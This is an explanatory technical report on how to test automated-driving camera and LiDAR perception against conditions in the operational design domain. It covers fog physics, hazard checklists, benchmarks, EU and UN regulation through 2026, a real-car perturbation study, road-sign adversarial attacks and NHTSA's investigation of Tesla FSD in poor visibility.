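The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the roads, weather, light, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, calls the concept "founding but broad". ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. It sorts ODD attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, and illumination.

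To turn an ODD into tests, an engineer works out how each condition affects the light or the camera, then writes that effect as an image operation with adjustable strength.

| ODD condition | Effect on the light or the camera | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Droplets scatter light | Less contrast and a grey veil, both increasing with distance |
| Rain | Drops on the windscreen bend light, wet roads reflect it | Local blur and distortion, mirror images |
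| Low sun | Light scatters inside the lens, the sensor saturates | Flare, white areas without detail |
| Night | Few photons arrive, exposures get longer | Noise and motion blur |

One condition can require several perturbation families, as rain does. The physics of the condition also determines how strong a perturbation should be. A pixel that collects $N$ photons has a random variation of about $\sqrt{N}$, so 10,000 photons give noise of 1% of the signal and 100 photons give 10%. If the ODD includes unlit roads, the engineer can use the light level, the lens and the exposure time to calculate how much noise to add.

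This only works if the ODD contains numbers, because nobody can derive a range of strengths from an entry such as "light fog". In its comments on draft rules from the European Commission (2021), UITP, an association of public transport operators, said it wanted operators to know the minimum range of vision in fog and the maximum rainfall "according to an official definition". As published, the final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), includes a form for manufacturers that has one entry for the ODD and its boundary conditions, with no list of quantities.

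A model's 99% detection rate for pedestrians is an average over some distribution of images, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that defining this distribution requires a validated ODD. The rest of the system must then keep images from outside the ODD away from the model. A visibility limit of 100 m is therefore useful only if the car can detect when visibility drops below it, so tests should include visibility somewhat below the limit.

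### Fog at 100 m visibility

Fog does two things to an object's image. It removes part of the light coming from the object, and it adds light that the droplets have scattered towards the camera, called airlight. With the object's true brightness $J$, airlight $A$ and the surviving fraction $t$, the camera records

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At 100 m visibility, an object 50 m away keeps $0.05^{0.5}$, or about 22%, of its contrast.

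If a dark car has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the airlight is 0.8, the camera records $0.2 \times 0.22 + 0.8 \times 0.78$, or about 0.67. The car changes from nearly black to light grey, a difference of about 119/255, which is some fifteen times a budget of 8/255. Other visibilities give the following results for the same car at 50 m.

| Visibility | Contrast kept | Recorded brightness | Change | Multiple of 8/255 |
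|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 5% | 0.77 | 145/255 | 18 |
| 100 m | 22% | 0.67 | 119/255 | 15 |
| 200 m | 47% | 0.52 | 81/255 | 10 |
| 1,000 m | 86% | 0.28 | 21/255 | 2.7 |

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, so for this car even the thinnest fog lies outside the 8/255 budget of the PGD test. Raising the budget to 119/255 would include the 100 m fog but make the test useless, because an attacker could then turn almost any picture into a nearly uniform grey.

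Passing a fog test does not guarantee passing a PGD test either. For a given scene, this fog model has only two settings, visibility and airlight, and a tester can try a fine grid of both. PGD can change every colour value separately, so a perception model that is right at every point of the grid can still fail under a faint pattern that no fog would produce. Adversarial training can even improve a model's PGD results while making it worse on fog, as happened with Yin and colleagues' model.

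Fog and an attack together may be worse than either alone. Suppose the road behind the car has a brightness of 0.4 and is at about the same distance. The car and the road differ in brightness by 51/255 in clear air, but by only about 11/255 in the 100 m fog. An attacker who can change each pixel of the recorded image by up to 8/255 could brighten the darker of the two and darken the other, reducing the difference by up to 16/255. That is enough to erase the difference in the fog, but less than a third of the difference in clear air.

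The severity of a fog test also depends on the dataset. At 100 m visibility, an object 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast, while one 80 m away keeps 9%. The same fog would therefore be a milder test on recordings from a slow shuttle, where most objects are close, than on motorway recordings. Two teams could both report accuracy in "fog at 100 m" even though their tests differed greatly in severity.

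LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, needs a separate fog formula because each pulse crosses the fog twice. If the laser light fades at about the same rate as visible light, the return from 50 m is only 5% as strong as in clear air. Droplets near the sensor also cause false returns. The camera formula assumes even fog in daylight, but at night a car's own headlights supply most of the scattered light.

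### From hazards to triggering conditions

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, but an engineer can go through all of them without thinking of a person in dark clothing in the shadow of a bridge. Hazard analysis starts from a failure, such as a car not braking at a crossing. The engineer asks which perception error could cause it, for example a missed pedestrian, and then what could cause that error.

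ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against low sun. The standard calls a circumstance that leads to such a hazard a triggering condition. EU law contains a similar idea in the European Commission's definition of operational safety, which covers missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

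ISO 34502, also from 2022, divides the causes of critical scenarios into disturbances of traffic, perception and vehicle control. Engineers derive the perception disturbances from how each sensor works, so the lists for a camera, a radar and a LiDAR differ. For example, a wet road may barely affect a radar's detection of a lorry, but it can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor and leave a gap in the LiDAR's data on the road.

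CV-HAZOP is a much more detailed list for cameras. It adapts a method from the chemical industry, in which a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if some quantity were higher, lower or absent. The checklist divides vision into light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. It pairs each part's properties with guide words for how they might go wrong. Defocus blur, for instance, comes under the observer's focus.

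In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used the checklist to choose perturbations. They dropped entries about the algorithm, multiple cameras and time because they could not express these as changes to a single image, which left 954 of 1,470 entries. They then took 50 image transformations from a software library and ImageNet-C. Of these, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those had a continuously adjustable strength. Keeping one transformation per entry left eight: defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to colour channels, contrast and brightness.

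Hundreds of possible hazards thus became eight tests, none of which covered fog. Much of the reduction came from limiting the tests to transformations the software already supported, so the eight reflect convenience more than the range of hazards. An engineer who uses the checklist should keep the entries that have no matching transformation, because they show what the tests leave out.

### Situation coverage

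Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* that existing guidance, including ISO 21448 and AMLAS, recognises robustness as important but gives no systematic way to identify the full range of degraded conditions. AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The researchers propose treating the camera's possible states as a grid and deriving a requirement from each row.

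They start from an earlier list of thirty "noise factors" that can degrade an automotive camera. Sensor engineers and safety assessors would use the ODD to pick the relevant ones, keeping only factors that change the brightness or position of pixels. Each factor gets two or three states, such as normal, low or high for a lens scratch. The experts also note which factors tend to occur together, so that impossible combinations can be excluded.

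The next stage lists the combinations within each group of factors.

| Group | Number of factors | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | 5 | Misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | Ageing electronics, degraded lens | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | Scratches, obstructions, impact | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | Saturation, extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
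| System interaction | 4 | Windscreen distortion, interference, attacks | 24 |

In the last stage, each row becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, the car is 50 m from a crossing, and the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions of a stated row. The first row of the usage grid specifies an undamaged camera. The same requirement then applies to later rows, which might specify a lightly scratched lens, for example. This improves on "the detector shall be robust" because a tester can see which rows nobody has tried.

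The grid's environment group has no row for fog or rain, so it could not produce the example in the previous pages without additions from the ODD. The grid also omits factors that only affect the frame rate or drop frames, so it misses failures that matter to a system tracking a pedestrian across frames. It represents all attacks with a single true-or-false factor.

A more basic problem is how the states are defined. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a "low" scratch as one the AI can tolerate and a "high" scratch as one that impairs object detection. If a state is defined by its effect on the detector, requiring the detector to work under a high scratch is contradictory, and a better detector would change what "high" means. A physical measure, such as the share of the lens that the scratch covers, would avoid this. Theirs is a position paper that uses expert input only as an illustration,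 so a real application could well do better.

Combining conditions across groups is also difficult. The five grids have 252 rows in total, but taking one row from each gives about 81 million possible situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of states at least once. With these 22 factors, that would take fewer than thirty situations, but it would miss failures that need three conditions together.

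*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes such a failure. In one experiment, several extreme conditions coincided with a tree that blocked part of the view, and perception no longer gave reliable or consistent results. The study concludes that the car was far outside its ODD. But an ODD with separate limits for rain and darkness allows both to reach their limits at the same time, so a manufacturer who wants to exclude that combination has to do so explicitly.

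### How much change a person can tolerate

Where the ODD gives no number, human vision can supply one. Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the model's either. To compare different transformations they needed a common measure of strength, which they call visual change:

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if people cannot see the change, or it improves the image} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

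VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard estimate of how much of the original image's visual information survives. It equals 1 when nothing is lost.

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 online participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each picture showed a car. For each of the eight transformations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, and five people judged every picture, giving 80,000 judgements in all. They sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They also looked for a second threshold, where people's answers stopped agreeing with those they gave for the originals. They tested four of the transformations on CIFAR-10 as well.

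| Transformation | Limit for accuracy, ImageNet | Limit for accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 for brightness on ImageNet, so one of its two figures must be wrong.) People tolerated much less on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images are already blurred. Human limits therefore depend on the dataset as well, and Hu and colleagues warn against reusing them for a different kind of image. A carmaker would need new experiments with its own cameras and task, though these cost little compared with labelling a training set.

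The standard benchmark ImageNet-C includes brightness changes beyond the limits people tolerated, but its noise, defocus blur and frost don't reach those limits. A model could therefore do well at all five frost levels and still fail on frosted pictures that people recognise easily.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but we can learn little about the models from this. The test adds a margin for sampling error, about one percentage point in this case, so a model would have to be about a point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet-50 classified 99.5% of the clean images correctly, so it would have needed more than 100% on the noisy ones. Larger samples would fix this by shrinking the margin. The drop in accuracy from clean to noisy images, which was only 0.45 percentage points for ResNet-50, is more informative than whether a model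 passed.

The human baseline may be misleading for driving. Accuracy is averaged over the whole tolerated range, which can hide failures under the strongest perturbations. Drivers also look for longer than a fifth of a second, and they slow down when they cannot see. Still, the European Commission uses a similar comparison in EU law, defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. But a car could easily exceed that risk if it sees no better than a person in fog and doesn't slow down as a person would.

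### What an attacker can reach

An attacker's options depend on access and are not limited by weather or human vision. An engineer can ask which part of the path from the scene to the model the attacker could alter.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Suitable perturbation family |
|---|---|---|
| Software between camera and model | Any pixel value | Small changes across the whole image, under a norm budget |
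| Objects beside the road | The surface of one object | Large changes in a limited area, seen from many angles |
| A line of sight to the sensor | The light that reaches it | Bright spots, coloured light, false LiDAR returns |

The ℓ∞ budget used in most research on defences fits only the first row, and that fit is somewhat awkward because an attacker who controls the software could replace the whole image and would need to keep the change small only to avoid detection. A PGD test is therefore better understood as a search for weaknesses than as a simulation of a likely attack.

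A sticker on a road sign is a very different perturbation. If it covers 5% of a 224×224 picture and changes each colour value there by 0.5, its ℓ2 norm is about 43, compared with 12.2 for a change of 8/255 everywhere. It must also keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. Testers model this by searching for the change $\delta$ that does the most harm on average over viewing conditions $v$ drawn from a range $T$:

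$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim T}\left[L(\theta, v(x,\delta), y)\right]$$

The ODD also determines the distances, angles and lighting in $T$. The 2026 sensitivity study included an experiment with an altered stop sign, in which perception stayed outside the acceptable range as the car approached. This result applies to one kind of alteration and does not cover light aimed at the camera.

The assumption that the model will stay secret from attackers is weak, because anyone can buy a production car and study it. Tests against physical changes should therefore use adaptive attacks, as tests of digital defences should.

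### What driving benchmarks contain

Most developers start from a published corruption set instead of building all these perturbations themselves, and the early sets for driving came from ImageNet-C. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied its 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. ImageNet-C has fog, snow, frost and extra brightness but no rain, darkness or glare. Its fog is a cloudy pattern laid over the picture without regard to distance, so a car at 10 m fades as much as one at 100 m.

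*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) introduced Foggy Cityscapes, which uses the formula from the fog example with a distance estimate for each pixel. Its three fog levels correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m, so a developer whose ODD extends to the example's 100 m would have to generate thicker fog.

Later sets are broader. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR, including snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight, sensor noise, missing LiDAR points, motion, distorted objects, and sensors misaligned in space or time. *RoboBEV* (2023) covers systems that combine several cameras into a view from above. Its eight corruptions include darkness, a failed camera and lost frames, which the situation-coverage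 grid leaves out. *Robo3D* (2023) defines eight corruptions for LiDAR, including fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference from other sensors.

Unlike Shahbeigi and colleagues' factors, the three newer sets do not include scratches, dirt on the lens or distortion from the windscreen, although any car will have some of these as it ages. They apply one corruption at a time and contain no attacks. Their severity levels are mostly simulation settings, which an engineer has to convert before comparing them with an ODD limit in millimetres of rain per hour. A developer can still use the sets as a first check, but a high average score does not show how well a system will perform in a particular ODD.

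### Standards and law at the end of 2026

The main standards leave the choice of perturbation family to the user. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, including robustness, and collect evidence that the component meets them, but they choose the perturbations and strengths themselves. ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural networks in general. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess robustness, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a stated domain. The user must specify this domain, for example all changes of at most 8/255 or a range of brightness.

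ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on showing that a whole automated driving system is safe. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, systems already in use or under development when ISO/TS 5083 was published are exempt from its scope.

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that conventional vehicle rules fix a test procedure with a few conditions and a pass mark. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements over a range of operating conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and authorities can retest cars already on sale. An advantage is that manufacturers have no fixed test to tune their systems to, but the drawback is that regulators no longer specify the perturbation strengths that a car must withstand.

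The 2022 EU regulation is an example of the newer kind. Its definitions mention heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras as conditions that can lead to critical scenarios, but set no visibility, rainfall or light levels for them. Manufacturers must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The regulation remains in force in a version consolidated in March 2026. JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published accompanying guidance on describing an ODD, generating scenarios and measuring their coverage.

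The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and explicitly mentions adversarial examples, but it sets no perturbation budget. These duties do not apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect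 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That period was due to end in late January 2027, so the regulation was still legally a draft at the end of 2026. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has effect only through national law. Each country decides whether to incorporate some or all of it, as NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

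Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the draft global regulation required an ODD to state weather and lighting but kept its performance requirements general and qualitative.

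The most concrete demand concerns coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Other quoted passages extend this to conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it may overstate how much the regulation demands, but the quoted wording gives an assessor grounds to ask about fog at 100 m. The wording also leaves the manufacturer to propose the coverage target.

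In the autumn, regulators were still working out how to apply the rules. A UK paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. The Netherlands proposed to regulate AI through the manufacturer's organisation and processes, which would avoid product-specific AI tests. Japan asked whether systems in which one model does everything from perception to decisions need separate requirements. A draft guide to interpreting both texts, which covers test environments and the structure of a safety case, went to the World Forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

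National rules may become more detailed. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative had told the UN working group that the national rules would build on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions. The United States is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on verification and validation, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

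## From perception errors to driving failures

Most developers start with model-level benchmarks, which score a perception model's outputs on recorded driving data. In a system-level test, the car acts on those outputs, so a wrong output changes where the car goes and what its sensors pick up next. If the perturbations that degrade a model's outputs most were also the ones that make a car crash, testers could do nearly all their work on recordings, which is cheap and safe. Whether the same perturbations do both seems to depend on the sensor and on how the rest of the car uses the model's outputs.

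### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations from published sets, adding a few of their own. (They give the number of camera perturbations as 42 when discussing the results, but their list has 41.) They tried them on two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat.

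The camera system is end-to-end, meaning that one network turns an image into a steering command. The network is small, with five convolutional layers and three others, and follows DAVE-2, a design from 2016. The LiDAR system, Autoware Mini, is modular, with separate parts for perception, planning and control. Its perception part removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. None of these steps is trained, so the LiDAR half of the study tests a hand-written detector, and its results may not apply to neural ones.

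The tests had three stages.

1. On recordings, they perturbed a 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and compared each system's outputs with its outputs on the clean recording.
2. On the car's own computers, they replayed recordings and timed each perturbation. A camera perturbation had to finish within 33 ms and a LiDAR perturbation within 200 ms, roughly the time before the next image or point cloud arrives.
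3. On the road, they injected the perturbations into the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. The public street had bends, no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocking the lane.

The second stage removed five camera perturbations, including fog and falling rain, so nobody drove the camera system through synthetic fog. It also removed eleven LiDAR perturbations. One physics-based snow model needed an average of 36 seconds per point cloud. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote faster approximations of weather, in which a point at distance $d$ survives with probability

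$$P(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

and false returns appear near the sensor. They describe $\alpha$ only as a severity setting, with no visibility in metres attached. The approximation of fog was also harsher than the physics-based versions. On average the detector kept 77% of its detections under it, compared with 88% and 95% under the other two. The car hit something at all three strengths of the approximate fog, but it might have coped with the milder versions.

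### Large errors that were harmless and small errors that were not

For the camera system, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the steering commands for clean and perturbed images. The commands are in radians of steering-wheel rotation, so a mean squared difference of 0.10 corresponds to a typical difference of $\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$ radians, or 18 degrees at the wheel. For the LiDAR system, they measured the share of the original detections that remained after the perturbation. Some of the driving results were the reverse of what one would expect from these scores.

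| Perturbation | Average effect on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, high-pass filter | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera, raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Route completed |
| LiDAR, uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | Failure after 10% of the route at one strength |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failure at all three strengths |
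| LiDAR, random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | Route completed |

Raindrops produced a typical steering difference of 51 degrees, but the car still finished. The high-pass filter produced a smaller difference of 18 degrees, and the car crashed. JPEG compression, with a steering error of 0.35, made the car oversteer at three of the five compression strengths.

The researchers tested the car with each perturbation at its strongest setting first and tried weaker settings only after a failure, so "completed" or "passed at all strengths" means that the car passed only one run, at the strongest setting. Given this order, the car must have failed under uniform noise at the strongest setting and passed at the next one down, although the paper's text calls the failing strength intensity 1, which sounds like the mildest. Even at the strongest setting, the detector kept 90% of its detections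 under uniform noise.

Striking pairs are easy to find among 72 perturbations, so the table below includes all 36 camera and 20 LiDAR perturbations that the researchers used in driving tests, grouped by their average effect on the recordings.

| System | Average effect on recordings | Perturbations driven | Failed at one or more strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Steering error above 1 | 6 | 6 |
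| Camera | Steering error 0.19 to 0.80 | 13 | 7 |
| Camera | Steering error 0.17 or less | 17 | 2 |
| LiDAR | Under 80% of detections kept | 5 | 4 |
| LiDAR | 80% to 92% kept | 7 | 7 |
| LiDAR | Over 93% kept | 8 | 5 |

For the camera system, errors on the recordings predicted driving failures fairly well. The six perturbations with the largest errors each made the car fail at three or more strengths. Of the seventeen with the smallest errors, only two made it fail, both only at the strongest setting. For the LiDAR system, the share of detections kept barely predicted which perturbations caused failures.

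Lambertenghi and colleagues are more pessimistic about the camera results. They report a rank correlation of 0.56 between steering error and failure, which they call moderate, and no overlap between the five cases with the largest steering error and the five with the highest failure rate. The lack of overlap probably means very little. Each case is one perturbation at one strength, and the researchers seem to have driven each only once. If so, the about three dozen cases that ended in failure all tie at a failure rate of 100%, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

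For LiDAR, the rank correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.61. Some of this correlation may come from comparing different strengths of the same perturbation, since stronger noise causes more lost detections and makes a crash more likely, as a developer would already expect. It is harder to know which kind of perturbation to worry about, and the recordings were of little help with that.

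### Where the averages go wrong

An average squared error ignores the direction and timing of the errors, and both matter to a moving car. For small angles, a constant error $\delta$ in the angle of the front wheels moves a car sideways by about

$$y = \frac{v^2 \delta t^2}{2L}$$

after $t$ seconds, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the distance between the axles. Take 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), axles 2.8 m apart, and a steering wheel that turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, all typical of a family car. An error of 0.32 radians at the steering wheel is then 0.021 at the front wheels, and after three seconds the car is about a metre off course. If the same error flips between left and right at every image, the car ends up about a centimetre off course. The mean squared error is 0.10 in both cases.

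While driving, a camera system detects when it is drifting and steers back, unless the perturbation hides the visual cues it steers by. A recording cannot test this, because the next image is the same however the system steers. The measurements on the road suggest that different perturbations cause different problems. Glass blur gave a large sideways deviation with fairly steady steering, while histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, gave the least steady steering of any completed run. The results table has no unperturbed run on the same route, so it is hard to say how much of the deviation or unsteadiness the perturbations caused.

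The LiDAR score has a different weakness. It counts the original detections that survive but not new, false ones. Noise that creates a phantom obstacle could make the planner steer around it while leaving the score near 100%.

The detection rate also doesn't show when the misses occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear in successive point clouds during the drives, and they think this kept the planner from settling on a path. In the run that the car completed under uniform noise, it detected vehicles within 5 m 94% of the time. If all the misses in a one-minute drive came together, the car would fail to detect these vehicles for 3.6 seconds, long enough to travel 20 m.

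The road also mattered. Failures clustered at a few places, and different perturbations often caused failures at the same one. The camera system mostly failed at the start of the route, around a bend in the middle and near the end, while most LiDAR failures were collisions at one early spot. A perturbation that seems harmless on a straight, empty road might therefore still cause a failure on a more difficult stretch. The 16 LiDAR perturbations that caused failures may also reveal fewer than 16 separate weaknesses, since many of them may have exposed the same one at the same parked cars.

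### Training on perturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also fine-tuned the camera network on the training images and one perturbed copy of each, with the perturbation and its strength chosen at random. They then alternated between the original and fine-tuned networks in drives over the full 450 m street, three times each per condition, with real weather and dirt instead of synthetic perturbations.

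| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Fine-tuned network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of twelve runs, and the fine-tuned network completed all twelve. The fine-tuned network also drove slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions, so the researchers found no drop in performance like the one noise training caused on foggy CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is that they trained on dozens of perturbation families at once, whereas noise augmentation uses one.

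A network that completes twelve runs in a row could still have a failure rate of about one run in five. The training perturbations included glare and raindrops, so these do not count as held-out families, although the real versions looked different from the synthetic ones. Wet roads are a better test of transfer because no training perturbation imitated them. The comparison also lacks a network that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary images. Both networks learned to drive on the test street, so some of the gain could be specific to that street.

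The raindrop results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. The original network completed its one run with synthetic raindrops at the strongest setting, on part of the same street, but failed all three runs with real raindrops, after 35% to 61% of the full route. Chance, the longer route, or differences in light and traffic could explain this. The synthetic raindrops may also have been too easy, in which case a tester who relied on them would have approved a car that could not complete the route with real drops on the windscreen.

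In the wet-road runs, the same network in the same condition left the road once, hit something once and finished once, which shows how much the outcome of a single drive depends on chance. If a perturbation makes the car fail half the time, a single run misses the problem half the time, and three runs miss it one time in eight. Many individual results in the large study could therefore change if the runs were repeated, including the high-pass filter's crash near the end of the route. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single result, but it comes from one street, one car, a low fixed speed and a camera network much smaller than those in cars on sale.

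### Attacks on road signs

The perturbations in that study were all corruptions. Research on attacks has also found a gap between perception errors and driving failures, but mostly in the opposite direction, where an attack fools the model and has little effect on how the car drives.

Earlier papers on attacks that hide stop signs from an object detector had measured success only at the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) evaluated representative published attacks against a complete driving system, and none led to a traffic violation. However, an attack they designed with the whole system in mind raised the violation rate by around 70%.

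Part of this gap arises because a car approaching a sign gets many chances to see it. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of images and the misses are independent. Over two seconds at 30 images a second, the chance of hiding it in every image is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. The true chance would be higher because real misses are far from independent: the same sticker in the same light tends to cause the same mistake. Whether or not the misses are independent, a 90% success rate on separate images is a poor estimate of the risk.

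In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested academic attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One model of car can therefore have a serious weakness even when the average success rate is low. A likely reason for the low average is that commercial systems commonly store the location of a sign once they have detected it. Such a system needs to detect a real sign only once, so an attacker has to hide the sign during the car's whole approach. Storing locations could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, because one brief false detection would persist.

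### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Controlled tests on a public street cannot cover millions of cars in ordinary use. Since October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating a case on that scale, the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, and FSD now perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla made the change, it added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

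NHTSA opened its first inquiry, PE24031, after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that inquiry and replaced it with a deeper one, EA26002. NHTSA's opening summary for EA26002, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in its closing summary for PE24031, which has the same title (2026). The opening summary lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more incidents that may be related.

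The alleged defect is that the warning software does not detect when visibility has become too poor and tell the driver in time. Blinded cameras alone would not be this defect, because a system that detects the loss of visibility can hand over to the driver. A test that scores only the detection of cars and pedestrians would therefore miss the alleged defect. The warning software needs its own tests, which should count both missed cases of poor visibility and false alarms, because drivers would soon ignore a warning that sounded on every sunny day.

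The agency has the crash reports, and FSD uses only cameras. Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that the update would have prevented any of the three.

The agency's other points are its interpretation of evidence it is still collecting. NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also describes further crashes from Tesla's responses, and says that in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes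 this could have led to under-reporting, but it has not said that any particular crash is missing. It has not found that the cars have a defect, but it writes in its summaries that the available data "raise concerns".

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Some of its public statements claim more for the system than its warnings to drivers do. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and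 asks whether such statements match what the system can do.

Tesla's broader defence is its crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. Even if these figures are right, they cannot show how safely FSD drives in glare or fog. If 1% of miles were in such conditions and the crash rate there were ten times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate would be only 9% higher than the rate elsewhere, which would barely show in a comparison between rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

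The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, several of which ask for the kind of evidence that an auditor would want:

- the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measures such as visibility where Tesla has them;
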